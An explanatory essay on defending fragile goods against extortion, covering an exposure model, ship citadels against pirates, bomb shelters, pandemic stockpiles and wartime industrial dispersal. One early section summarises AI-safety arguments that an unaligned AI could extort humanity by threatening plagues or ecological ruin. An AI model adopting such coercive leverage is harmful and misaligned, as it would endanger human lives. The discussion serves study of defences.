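# Protecting Fragile Goods from Extortion by Hardening, Dispersal and Backup

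## How threats against valued things produce leverage

Extortion is threatening to harm someone, or something they value, unless they make a concession such as paying money, giving up territory, releasing a prisoner or changing a policy. Many responses target the person making the threat. Police arrest kidnappers, navies hunt pirates, and governments announce that they will never pay. Another response is to protect the thing under threat. Its owner can put it behind walls, spread it over many places, copy it, or keep a protected stock from which to rebuild it, so that a threat to destroy it is worth less. Shipowners, hospitals, museums, seed banks and armies have all tried versions of this. The same problem has come up in research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where some writers expect people to share the world with machines that have much less to lose.

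The economist Thomas Schelling gave a classic account of this kind of leverage in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its preface, reprinted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), starts from the fact that destroying is easier than making. A delinquent with a box of matches can burn down in an hour a house that took several man-years to build, and poisoning dogs costs less than raising them. The first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates taking a thing by force from making its owner hand it over. Force has to overcome the other side's strength, while a threat to hurt has to influence the other side's choice. Schelling wrote that hostages "represent the power to hurt in its purest form." Such a threat works best when nobody carries it out, and it requires that the victim have something to lose and that the threatener know what it is.

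Suppose a thief steals a doctoral student's laptop, which holds the only draft of her thesis, and threatens to wipe it unless she pays $2,000. The thief is the threatener, and the student is the defender, the party that values what is under threat. The draft is the hostage, which here means any person, place, object or system whose threatened loss someone uses to extract a concession. It is also a fragile good, something valued that is much easier to destroy than to restore, because the thief can erase three years of her work in a minute. Her exposure is the largest concession the threat could rationally extract from her, which depends little on the laptop's resale value. If she would pay $5,000 to avoid writing the thesis again, and trusts the thief to keep his word, her exposure is $5,000. If a friend has last week's draft, her exposure falls to what she would pay to avoid redoing a week's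 work.

Extortion is harder to tell from hard bargaining than this case suggests. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI researchers, distinguishes them by comparing each outcome with the default, meaning what would have happened without any threat. In extortion, the victim ends up worse off than the default by surrendering, and also by resisting if the threatener then carries out the threat. Carrying it out hurts the threatener too, so the only reason to make the threat was to force a surrender. A shopkeeper who refuses to lower a price leaves the customer at the default. But people disagree about defaults. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet Union assumed that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Physical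 protection doesn't require anyone to settle this first, so the friend's copy helps the student whichever party is in the right.

### Rivals with less to lose

Schelling observed that a driver who hogs the road is threatening a collision and counting on the other driver to value his own car and limbs. The threat does not work on an unmanned vehicle. Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about a similar problem.

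*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that their holder can later use for any purpose. The name comes from game theory, where a player who can copy an opponent's winning strategy cannot be at a disadvantage. The paper builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor. If people and their aligned AIs hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 per cent, the people can divide into 99 groups, each with as large a share as the AI and strategies as good as its own. By symmetry, every group should do as well as the AI, and people should keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

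The symmetry breaks if one side has something to protect that the other does not. Christiano listed this as one way the assumption could fail and called it "human fragility". People need to stay alive during the contest, so an AI indifferent to them could gain by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems they depend on. People could not make the same threat, because a plague would not endanger the AI. (Christiano also raised the idea of storing humans for later revival.) A related entry on his list, "value-sensitive bargaining", covers negotiations in which all parties could be ruined. Taylor's argument assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain. When everyone can lose at once, the party that minds general destruction least can use the threat of it to bargain, with results that are hard to predict.

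Christiano qualified the point about fragility by noting that whatever a machine values also depends on infrastructure that an enemy can damage. The difference between people and machines is therefore one of degree, and protective measures can change how large it is. In the comments under the post, Wei Dai argued that Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption was closer to a goal of working on whatever would make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for use in arguments, though he would welcome a better name for the goal. On Dai's reading, a shelter or a spare water supply helps a little to make strategy-stealing possible.

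Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem in July 2025, in a San Francisco talk called *Can goodness compete?* He set aside the difficulty of aligning AI and asked whether good values would lose to other values even when equally capable machines served both. He focused mostly on "locust-like" values, which favour consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. He also listed "unique vulnerabilities" among other handicaps, giving the example that serving good values may require protecting frail biological humans. When a questioner asked whether such handicaps would fall on only one side, he conceded that this depended on his choice of rival, since a bad value system might also require protecting weak, vulnerable humans, and the disadvantage would then disappear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats threats as a general hazard when groups with different values share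 the future, since a group could commit itself to producing what others abhor unless they meet its demands. All of this is theoretical. No one has observed such a contest, so evidence about protection has to come from older kinds of extortion.

### When a threat is worth making

A good's fragility is not enough to make extortion profitable. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* analyzes the problem with a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press, and she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

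A companion piece, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, turns the example into ratios. Alice can gain $1,000 and stands to lose $500, a ratio of 2. Bob loses $1,000 if he gives in and $9,000 more than that if he refuses and she presses the button, a ratio of about 0.11. Pressing the button does $10,000 of harm to Bob and costs Alice $500, a ratio of 20. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1, and he thinks a single unfavourable ratio is enough to prevent this. If the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2 and the threat would look foolish. If she demanded $9,000, the second would rise to 9 and Bob might as well refuse and accept the risk. Similarly, either superpower in the Cold War could do enormous harm to the other, but neither could plausibly demand payment by threatening to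 drop the bomb, because it had too much to lose in return. The thresholds are rules of thumb drawn from examples like these, and Baumann does not test them against data.

Baumann argues that much of the game takes place before anyone makes a threat. A potential victim could acquire strong counterthreats, spread hostility to extortion among other people, or form coalitions that punish it. They could also accumulate resources that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge instead of money, or be so cooperative in general that anyone who threatened them would forfeit valuable trade. Finally, they could study extortion to find better defences. To see how a counterthreat helps, suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it if she attacks. The cost of attacking then rises from $500 to $2,500 for Alice, so her ratio of gain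 to loss falls from 2 to 0.4, and the ratio of Bob's loss to hers falls from 20 to 4.4. But Baumann notes that preparing a counterthreat can look exactly like preparing a threat, and that using it may leave both sides far worse off.

Four of the five preparations change the threatener's prospects, and the fifth is research. None makes Bob's money harder to destroy. This is a gap, because a counterthreat that fails to deter leaves Bob with nothing. Schelling made the general point that opposing armies can cancel each other out, whereas one side's suffering does little to reduce the other's. If Bob instead arranged to recover 80 per cent of whatever Alice destroys, her button would cost him only $2,000, and paying her $1,000 would save him only half of that. The second ratio would rise from 0.11 to 1, and the third would fall from 20 to 4. Without threatening anybody, Bob would have reached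 the edge of Baumann's region where extortion works.

### A simple model of exposure

A short formula shows where each kind of protection acts. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes a defender who weighs losses by their average size. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *w* the chance that the threatener carries it out after a refusal, *b* the chance that the threatener carries it out despite payment, *L* the loss from a successful attack, and *r* the share of that loss that the defender can restore. A defender who refuses expects to lose s × w × L × (1 − r). One who pays expects to lose the payment plus s × b × L × (1 − r). The most it makes sense to pay is the difference:

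exposure = s × (w − b) × L × (1 − r)

If *s* = 0.9, *w* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *r* = 0, refusal leads to an expected loss of 72. Payment leaves an expected loss of 9, because the threatener may break the bargain. The exposure is the difference, 63. The table varies the physical quantities and keeps *w* and *b* fixed.

| Situation | s | L | r | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 63 |
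| Hardened target | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 21 |
| Backup restoring 80% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.8 | 12.6 |
| Ten equal sites, threat to one | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Ten equal sites, all hit together | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 63 |

Hardening lowers the chance that an attack on a target succeeds, so it acts on *s*. Dispersal spreads a good over several sites so that one attack reaches only part of it, which reduces *L*. Redundancy, spare capacity that keeps a service running when an attacker destroys some of its parts, also reduces *L*. A backup, a separate copy from which the owner can restore a lost good, raises *r*. So does a reserve, a protected stock of people, organisms or supplies kept apart for recovery, though regrowing a herd or a forest takes far longer than reloading a file. The last row of the table covers common-cause failure, in which one event disables all the copies or spare parts at once. Ten warehouses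 on one flood plain, or ten servers that share a password, may protect their owner no better than one.

How high *r* can go depends on whether the owner would accept a copy in place of the original. Any adequate copy of the thesis would preserve what the student values about it. But if the thief had taken her dog, a second dog of the same breed would restore very little, because she values that particular dog, and *r* would stay near zero however much she spent.

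Because the terms multiply, each protection removes less exposure when another is already in place. In the example, hardening alone removes 42 units of exposure, but with the backup in place it removes only 8.4, lowering exposure from 12.6 to 4.2. An owner who can copy a thing cheaply may therefore get poor value from hardening the original. If no copy can replace it, hardening and dispersal have to provide nearly all the protection.

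The formula gives the most a threatener can collect, and the actual amount depends on bargaining. The cooperative-competitive value, a rule from game theory for dividing gains between two players, awards $500 to a player who can inflict $1,000 of harm at no cost. The threatener's costs also matter. If carrying out the threat in the table costs the threatener 30, in the same units, an unprotected target offers a gain of up to 63 and a ratio of 2.1 on Baumann's first measure. Hardening lowers the ratio to 0.7, below Baumann's threshold, and the backup lowers it to 0.42. Dispersal is less dependable. If hitting one site still costs 30, the ratio is 0.21 and the threat is pointless, but if hitting one of the ten sites costs only 3, the ratio is 2.1 again and a patient threatener can hit them one at a time.

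Baumann ran into the same difficulty when he imagined Alice's button taking $1,000 from each of ten people. If the ten fail to coordinate, she can threaten them separately without being punished. If they reliably punish her together, each is a poor target because each has little to hand over and nine allies. He was unsure whether splitting up helps on balance, and the answer seems to depend on whether the sites have a common defence.

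The term *b* usually gets too little attention. Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that threats often fail because targets expect punishment even if they comply. His introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, reports that American threats have succeeded in 18, 29 or 31 per cent of cases, depending on how one counts. Pauly calls the problem the assurance dilemma: the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of restraint less believable. A target may face several demands backed by the same punishment, or several enemies of whom only one has agreed to stop, or it may fear that its concession will reveal something that invites the next threat. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. For him, *b* had risen almost to the level of *w*, so exposure was close to zero.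 Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise hold that a coercer needs credible assurances as well as threats, and that the credibility of assurances comes from power and a reputation for restraint.

Pauly's detailed cases concern states under pressure over nuclear weapons, and a kidnapper who lives off ransoms has stronger commercial reasons to keep *b* low. But the cases illustrate how exposure differs from danger, since an untrustworthy threatener can extract less without the defender being any safer. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts exposure from 63 to zero but leaves the expected loss from refusal at 72. Hardening, dispersal and backup reduce both exposure and expected loss.

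### What the model leaves out

Reputation is the largest omission. Baumann points out that paying a $10,000 demand may cost the victim far more than $10,000 if it encourages other people to try. He gives the example of terrorists who hold an American journalist and ask for $1 million. The United States might value her life at far more than that and still do better to refuse, because payment would strengthen the group and advertise the method to others. He says the major Western powers all signed a commitment not to pay such ransoms, but only the United States and Britain have kept to it. Threateners also build reputations. Carrying out one threat makes the next more believable, so they can act to raise *w*, and a defender cannot treat it as fixed.

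The model also considers only one threat. A payment settles one demand, but the threatened good may be just as vulnerable the following year. A wall or a copy lowers exposure to every later threat of the same type, so a calculation based on one incident undervalues protection wherever threats recur. But threateners adapt. They may switch to another target or method after the defender protects the first, and this displacement can offset part of the gain.

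Finally, some attackers want the destruction itself. Schelling wrote that coercion by threat requires that the two sides' interests not be wholly opposed. An enemy whose greatest satisfaction is the victim's pain has no reason to trade it for a concession, and will inflict it anyway. For such an attacker, *w* and *b* are both close to 1. The formula then gives an exposure of zero, though the owner of the unprotected good in the example should expect to lose 90. Paying would achieve nothing, but hardening the target to s = 0.3 would still cut the expected loss to 30.

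## Shielding people from capture, bombardment and disease

In the exposure formula, a steel door or a concrete ceiling reduces only *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds, and does not make a life replaceable. Shipowners have used this kind of protection against pirates and governments have used it against bombs and rockets. Biosecurity researchers now propose it against engineered disease.

### The ship's citadel

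Somali pirates hijack ships for ransom but generally cannot sail them. Ibáñez Gómez explains in *Maritime Insecurity in the Gulf of Guinea* that they need the crew to steer a merchant ship to their base, where bargaining over the ransom begins. A citadel, a fortified room in which the crew can lock themselves, deprives the pirates of both hostages and navigators.

When a lookout spots an approaching skiff, the master raises the alarm, speeds up and turns sharply to make boarding harder. If that fails, the crew stop the engines, shut down the ship's systems, send a distress alert and lock themselves in. They report by radio or satellite telephone that everyone is inside, and wait. The pirates cannot move the drifting ship or reach the crew, and a warship may be on its way.

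In 2011, NATO, the multinational Combined Maritime Forces and the European Union's naval force (EUNAVFOR) set conditions for using a citadel off Somalia, according to Bruxelles2's *On the good use of the citadel against piracy*. Every crew member had to be inside, because pirates could take a sailor left on deck hostage, which would give a boarding party reason to hold back. The crew needed two means of communication, because a single short-range VHF radio was not enough. The pirates had to have no way into the engine room. The guidance also asked for food, water and battery power for at least three days, medical supplies, and a list of emergency numbers on the wall.

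Even a citadel that met all these conditions did not guarantee a rescue. The navies repeated this warning after pirates captured the German freighter Beluga Nomination, whose crew had shut themselves in and waited in vain for a warship. Ibáñez Gómez credits citadels with preventing dozens of hijackings and ranks them as the most effective non-lethal measure against Somali pirates, but adds that pirates have occasionally broken in or forced a crew out.

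### Recent attacks off Somalia and Yemen

On 6 November 2025, pirates armed with machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades boarded the Hellas Aphrodite, a tanker carrying gasoline from India to South Africa, about 700 nautical miles from Mogadishu. The 24 crew stayed in the citadel, in direct contact with EUNAVFOR throughout (EUNAVFOR, *Operation Atalanta Liberates the Merchant Tanker Hellas Aphrodite*, 2025). The pirates left after what EUNAVFOR called an early show of force. Spanish special forces from the frigate Victoria then boarded the tanker and released the crew (Gambrell, *EU vessel reaches ship raided by pirates off Somalia*, 2025). The hijacking lasted about 30 hours (Schuler, *EU Forces Free Hijacked Tanker 700 Miles Off Somalia*, 2025).

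The bulk carrier Golden Arsenal came under attack on 1 July 2026, about 110 nautical miles northeast of the Somali port of Bosaso. EUNAVFOR's *Operation Atalanta Coordinates Multinational Response to Pirate Attack on MV Golden Arsenal* reports that the crew stopped the ship, activated the distress alert and gathered in the citadel. A South Korean warship headed for the ship, followed by an Indian warship with a helicopter and a boarding team. The Indian team found no pirates on board and let the crew out of the citadel. The attack damaged some equipment and structures but injured nobody.

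On 10 September the crew of the Glamor stopped their ship and shut down all its systems before six pirates boarded. A Japanese reconnaissance aircraft made show-of-force flights overhead, and the pirates left the same day. EUNAVFOR's *Resolution of a Piracy Incident in the Gulf of Aden* (2026) attributes their departure to evidence that international forces were coming. It counts this as the seventh piracy case since April, at a time when pirates held 87 other seafarers. In the latest case, six armed pirates boarded the containership Marsa Virgo on 28 November. According to Schuler's *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (2026), the crew took refuge in the citadel and the pirates left, but the authorities have not disclosed why.

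Five other hijackings in 2026 lasted much longer. Their dates in the table come from EUNAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* (2026), and Schuler confirms that pirates still held the Asana at the end of November.

| Ship | Start of incident | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellas Aphrodite (citadel) | 6 November 2025 | About 30 hours | Pirates left; 24 crew safe |
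| Golden Arsenal (citadel) | 1 July 2026 | Two days at most | Indian Navy boarded; crew safe |
| Glamor (citadel) | 10 September 2026 | Less than a day | Pirates left; crew safe |
| Marsa Virgo (citadel) | 28 November 2026 | Sailing again by the next day | Pirates left; crew safe |
| Honour 25 | 21 April 2026 | 161 days | Police raid; five crew dead |
| Sward | 26 April 2026 | 138 days | Pirates left; crew safe |
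| Eureka | 2 May 2026 | 150 days | Pirates ran the ship aground; crew went home |
| Asana | 17 July 2026 | Over four months | Still in pirates' hands |
| Sibu 1 | 20 August 2026 | 36 days | Police raid; crew safe |

Accounts conflict over when the five crew members of the Honour 25 were killed. MarineLink's *Somali Pirates Kill Five Tanker Crew Members Before Rescue* (2026) quotes the government of Puntland, a semi-autonomous Somali state, as saying that the pirates killed five of the 17 crew before its operation began. EUNAVFOR lists the five deaths as a result of the operation. In either case, the pirates had the crew within reach when the police came. Four days earlier, the same police force had freed the Sibu 1 without losing any of the crew. A citadel removes much of the risk in a rescue, because pirates who cannot reach the crew cannot readily kill them when rescuers arrive.

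Nine ships are too few to show how much of the contrast between hours and months was due to the citadels. A crew with time to stop the engines and lock themselves in had probably seen the pirates coming, and that alertness helps in other ways too. The Eureka was at anchor off a Yemeni port when armed men boarded, so its crew may have had little warning. Help was also closer to some ships than to others. EUNAVFOR's summary of the five long cases does not mention whether those ships had citadels or whether anyone tried to use one. If pirates break into a citadel early, the case may later look like an ordinary hijacking, which would make citadels appear more reliable than they are.

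### How much the citadel contributes

Larger samples help only in part. *Situational crime prevention and worldwide piracy* (Shane, Piza and Mandala, 2015) compared successful and unsuccessful attacks among 4,902 that ships had reported to the International Maritime Bureau between 2000 and 2013. It counted an attack as successful if it ended in hijacking, ransom or theft. After adjusting for the time of day, the type of ship, the number of pirates, their weapons and other conditions, it found that gathering the crew in a safe room multiplied the odds that an attack would fail by 1.58, and evasive manoeuvres multiplied them by 27. If half of all attacks failed without either measure, about 61 per cent would fail with a safe room and 96 per cent with evasive manoeuvres.

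The comparison is unfair to safe rooms. Ships manoeuvre while the pirates are still alongside, whereas crews tend to retreat when boarding seems likely, so the crews who retreated were probably facing worse attacks. An attack also counts as successful if pirates empty the captain's safe while the crew are locked in the safe room, even though nobody has been kidnapped. Shane and colleagues acknowledged that ships report attacks voluntarily, that the data did not record each crew's experience, and that nobody had yet evaluated safe rooms themselves.

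Trends over time have a similar weakness, because naval action and protective measures on board arrived together and the figures can't separate their effects. Pristrom, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Flexible Model for Piracy and Robbery Assessment*, show that the share of Somali attacks that ended in a hijacking fell from 33 per cent in 2008 to 13 per cent in 2011 and zero in 2014. They credit naval action against pirate groups, better use of the industry's recommended practices, and armed guards. ICC's *As world piracy hits a new high, more ships are escaping* reports that Somali pirates made 199 attacks in the first nine months of 2011, up from 126 a year earlier, but that hijackings fell from 35 to 24. The International Maritime Bureau credited navies, recommended practices that included citadels, and other measures on board.

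Citadels are less useful off West Africa, where pirates often want to steal oil or valuables, or to kidnap a few people and take them ashore. Pristrom and colleagues note that some know how to run a tanker's pumps and transfer its cargo to another ship, so a crew who stop the engines may make the theft easier. Liwång (2016) analysed protection in these waters using an event tree, a diagram of the possible stages of an attack. Five types of measure were highly effective if the crew detected the attack during the approach, but only two were highly effective once the pirates had boarded. Liwång concluded that no single measure could protect a ship there. CIMSEC's *West Africa* describes an attack on a tanker off Nigeria in which local guards failed to stop the boarding and retreated to the citadel with the crew, and the pirates killed a crew member. Off Somalia, by contrast, pirates had not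 hijacked any ship with armed guards when that article appeared.

A shipowner can equip a citadel cheaply with a strong door, radios and supplies. Pirates must then either cut their way in or leave before a warship arrives. The naval patrols that make them hurry cost far more. Gambrell cites an estimate by the monitoring group Oceans Beyond Piracy that Somali piracy cost the world economy about $7 billion in 2011. Ransoms that year came to $160 million, or about two cents for every dollar of that cost. A citadel reduces what pirates can collect, but without patrols it only delays them. Shane and Magnuson warn in *What can Shippers do against Pirate Attacks?* that such measures work only for a limited time, because pirates may test them and eventually defeat them by force.

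### Shelters from bombardment

A ship's crew need to hold out for a few days at most, but a city under bombardment may need protection for years, and every resident needs a shelter close enough to reach in time.

Finland and Switzerland have come closest to providing a shelter place for every inhabitant. In 2023 Finland's interior ministry counted about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.86 places per inhabitant. Finnish law generally requires owners of new residential buildings with at least 1,200 square metres of floor space to include a shelter. In peacetime, many serve as storerooms, car parks or sports halls. Owners must be able to clear and equip them within 72 hours, so the system works best when a crisis builds gradually. Switzerland has around nine million places, about one per inhabitant, although coverage varies between cantons. Owners there have five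 days to make a shelter ready. Local authorities inspect shelters at least once every ten years, because door seals and ventilation units deteriorate even when unused.

Swiss builders who are exempt from providing a shelter pay a contribution instead. In 2024 the government proposed raising it from 800 to 1,400 francs a place. At the higher rate, nine million places would come to about 12.6 billion francs, but the country has built them over some six decades. Adding a shelter to a new building during construction is also much cheaper than digging one under an old building after a war has started.

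Warnings in Israel are much shorter. People in Sderot, next to Gaza, have about 15 seconds to reach cover after a siren, and people in Tel Aviv have about 90 seconds when the rockets come from Gaza. People can rarely reach a shelter at the end of the street in 15 seconds. Since the early 1990s, Israeli building rules have required new homes to have a protected space, commonly a reinforced room inside the apartment. Many older buildings still lack one.

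Israel's Iron Dome system fires missiles called interceptors to destroy incoming rockets in flight. It does not fire at rockets that it predicts will land on open ground. In *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (2018), Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher at Brock University in Canada, estimated that interceptors stopped less than 32 per cent of all hazardous rockets in the November 2012 fighting and between 59 and 75 per cent in the summer of 2014. He also estimated that they prevented three to six deaths, 120 to 250 injuries and $42 million to $86 million of property damage.

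Three to six deaths prevented is surprisingly few for such a well-known system. One likely reason is that warnings and shelters were already protecting many of the people in danger. In an invented example, 100 rockets are heading for a town, and each would injure one person if nobody took cover. Interceptors that stop two-thirds of them would then prevent 67 injuries. If sirens and shelters already prevent 80 per cent of injuries, only 20 remain, and the same interceptors prevent about 13. Hardening and backups overlap in the same way. Unlike sirens and shelters, interceptors also protect houses.

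Some attacks get through every layer of protection. In June 2025 an Iranian ballistic missile directly hit an apartment building in Petah Tikva, near Tel Aviv, and killed residents inside a protected room. Household shelters are built to withstand blast, fragments and falling debris, but only far thicker construction would survive a direct hit by a large warhead. People who cannot move quickly or are caught in the open also remain exposed.

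Attack is cheaper than defence when each shot needs an interceptor. A simple rocket from Gaza costs perhaps several hundred dollars, while an Iron Dome interceptor costs around $50,000 by common estimates. Interceptors are better value when compared with the harm they prevent. Several hundred of them cost tens of millions of dollars, about as much as the property damage in Armstrong's estimates, before counting injuries and deaths. But an attacker can still exhaust the supply by firing more rockets than the defender has interceptors. Shelters do not run out in this way. Once a city has built them, the tenth rocket adds very little to the burden of staying inside, though it does prolong the disruption of work and school.

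### Barriers against engineered disease

Unlike rockets, a plague (the threat in Christiano's example) spreads on its own, so the attacker does not have to spend money on each victim.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out a plan for the worst cases in an October 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that prevention might fail and advanced countermeasures might arrive too late, since essential services could collapse within weeks if workers were afraid to leave home. His plan relies heavily on simple equipment. It combines protective equipment, buildings with safer air, early detection, and medical countermeasures, which could follow once the other three had allowed time for them.

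The most useful item to stockpile is probably the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. US workplace rules give half-face models a protection factor of 10, so someone wearing a properly fitted mask should breathe in no more than a tenth of the contaminant in the surrounding air. Full-face models can reach 50. The filters trap particles physically, so they work even against an unidentified airborne organism. At an illustrative $20 each, masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $1 billion, plus storage and spare filters.

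Cleaning indoor air helps everyone in a room, including people whose masks fit badly. If an infected person releases particles at a steady rate and the air is well mixed, the concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate of removal, so going from one air change an hour to five cuts it by 80 per cent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a target of five in 2023, but many homes get less than one. A filter taped to a household fan can add several changes an hour in a small room for under $100. Ultraviolet lamps may do much better. Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that lamps emitting far-UVC, or short-wavelength ultraviolet light, removed more than 98 per cent of airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber.

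These protections multiply, as shelters and interceptors do. A respirator that lets through a tenth of the particles, worn in a room with a fifth of the usual concentration, reduces the inhaled dose to a fiftieth. But people take masks off to eat and sleep, often beside the family members most likely to infect them. Masks also can't protect people who caught the disease before the warning came, and filters don't protect crops or livestock.

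Early detection limits the number of people infected before that warning. If infections double every three days, sounding the alarm two weeks earlier means about 25 times fewer cases when people put on their masks. A disease with a long symptom-free period could spread widely before doctors noticed it, but laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs without waiting for a doctor to recognize a new illness. The CDC began testing volunteers among arriving air travellers in 2021, though testing at a handful of airports will miss an outbreak that starts elsewhere.

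Marginal costs favour the attacker at first, because one release could threaten everyone, while the defender must buy protection for each person. They look better for the defender over time, because the same respirator works against many airborne diseases and cleaner air reduces ordinary infections every winter, so part of the spending pays for itself even without an attack. Stockpiles have fallen far short of what such a defence would need. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, a disposable type, while the health department estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

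## Spreading people and industry over many sites

Shelters and masks protect people where they already live. Governments have also tried to move people, and the factories they work in, so that no single attack could reach many of them. Dispersal does far more to ensure that something survives an attack than to ensure that nobody is harmed.

Suppose a country divides an industry equally among several sites, and an enemy destroys each one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The last column of the table adds a 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that destroys every site at once.

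| Sites | Expected share lost | Chance of losing at least one site | Chance of losing every site | The same, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

The chance of losing all ten sites is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. But the expected loss is still 30 per cent, and the chance that all ten escape is only about 3 per cent. A general who needs some production to continue is now almost certain to get it. The workers are no safer, since each still has a 30 per cent chance of working at a site the enemy destroys.

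The same difference appears in extortion. If an enemy threatens all ten sites, a defender who values each of them equally has as much reason to make concessions as before dispersal, while a defender who needs only one to survive has almost none. The second defender's safety depends heavily on the sites failing independently. A 1 per cent chance of a common cause destroying every site makes total loss about 1,700 times as likely with ten sites, and increasing the number from five to ten then brings little benefit.

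### When dispersal reduces the loss

The table assumes that the enemy can attack every site. If each site needs a separate, expensive attack, the enemy may be able to attack only a few, and dispersal then also reduces the expected loss. Three bombs, each with a 0.3 chance of destroying its target, have a 66 per cent chance of destroying an industry concentrated at one site. If the industry is spread evenly over ten sites and each bomb is aimed at a different one, the bombs destroy 9 per cent of it on average.

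The need for guards can reverse this result, because an owner who disperses a good must also divide its guards. Suppose a raid has a 0.2 chance of success when all the guards defend one site, and a 0.8 chance when they are divided among ten. Raiders who can try each site once would destroy, on average, 20 per cent of the concentrated good but 80 per cent of the dispersed one. With the values of *w* and *b* used earlier, exposure rises from 14 to 56. Dispersal still reduces the expected loss if the raiders can reach only two of the ten sites, since they would then destroy an average of 16 per cent of the good, but not if they can reach three.

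How far apart the sites must be depends on the weapon. A larger bomb could destroy several sites at once, even if they were far enough apart when their owner built them.

### German aircraft factories

Germany dispersed its aircraft industry under heavy attack, and American investigators afterwards inspected the plants, read the files and questioned the managers. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) describes an industry that was well placed to withstand bombing even before the dispersal. Its newer plants stood in open country, and the Air Ministry usually limited each building to about 75,000 square feet. Most plants worked a single shift, so Germany could in theory have lost half its capacity and maintained output by adding a second shift.

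Manufacturers disliked dispersal because it was inefficient, and the high command disliked it because it was defensive. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when large bomber formations were attacking deep inside Germany. Karl-Otto Saur, who ran the programme, planned to split 27 main plants into 729 small ones. About 300 of the small plants were in use when the war ended.

Dispersal made Germany's aircraft industry very hard to destroy from the air. The Allies lost track of many sites and expected Germany to produce 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but it delivered 39,807 to its air force. They never found the exact location of any of the factories hidden in forests. The one at Gauting took two months to build and cost 700,000 reichsmarks. An underground plant at Kematen had less than half the working space, cost about six times as much and was unfinished after ten months. However,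 its workers lost no time to air raids, while those at Gauting lost about 50 hours a month.

The survey estimated that bombing reduced German output by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when reported production was 53,000. It attributed roughly half of that loss to the destruction of plants and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. On these figures, dispersal prevented Germany from building about one in eight of the aircraft it could otherwise have built. One official estimated that dispersed production needed 20 per cent more workers, including people to move, inspect and keep track of parts. Moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen delayed it by three months. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp laboured in those tunnels, and thousands of them died.

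Even so, the Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not dispersed. Nobody can check that estimate, but it suggests that dispersal prevented about as much lost production as it caused while the trains ran. The scattered plants made parts that had to be assembled elsewhere. If each of the ten sites in the table made a different essential part, losing any one of them would stop production, and the chance of losing at least one is 97 per cent. Saur's plan called for several sources of each part, which reduced this danger, but every source depended on the same railways and roads. Production fell sharply once Allied attacks had disrupted transport and fuel supplies, and the survey concluded that "dispersal defeated itself." By the end of the war, Germany was trying to concentrate production again, this time underground and in bunkers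 with concrete 20 to 30 feet thick.

### American cities and the atomic bomb

Other members of the bombing survey studied Hiroshima and Nagasaki and began to imagine American cities as targets. Galison's *War against the Center* traces American dispersal policy to this experience. All of Hiroshima's major factories were on the edge of the city and escaped serious damage, while medical facilities near the centre lay in ruins.

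In April 1946 the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller published a plan to disperse the whole country. According to a hostile account by the bookseller J. F. Ptak (2010), they wanted to empty every city of more than 50,000 people and resettle the inhabitants in new towns along a grid or in long ribbons. The plan called for 20 million new homes within ten years, at a cost of about $200 billion, close to a year's national output. They would have preferred underground cities but thought them too expensive. The physicist Leo Szilard gave a Senate committee a similar estimate, $20 billion a year for ten years, according to the newspaper report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He thought the Soviet Union could do the same job in two or three years.

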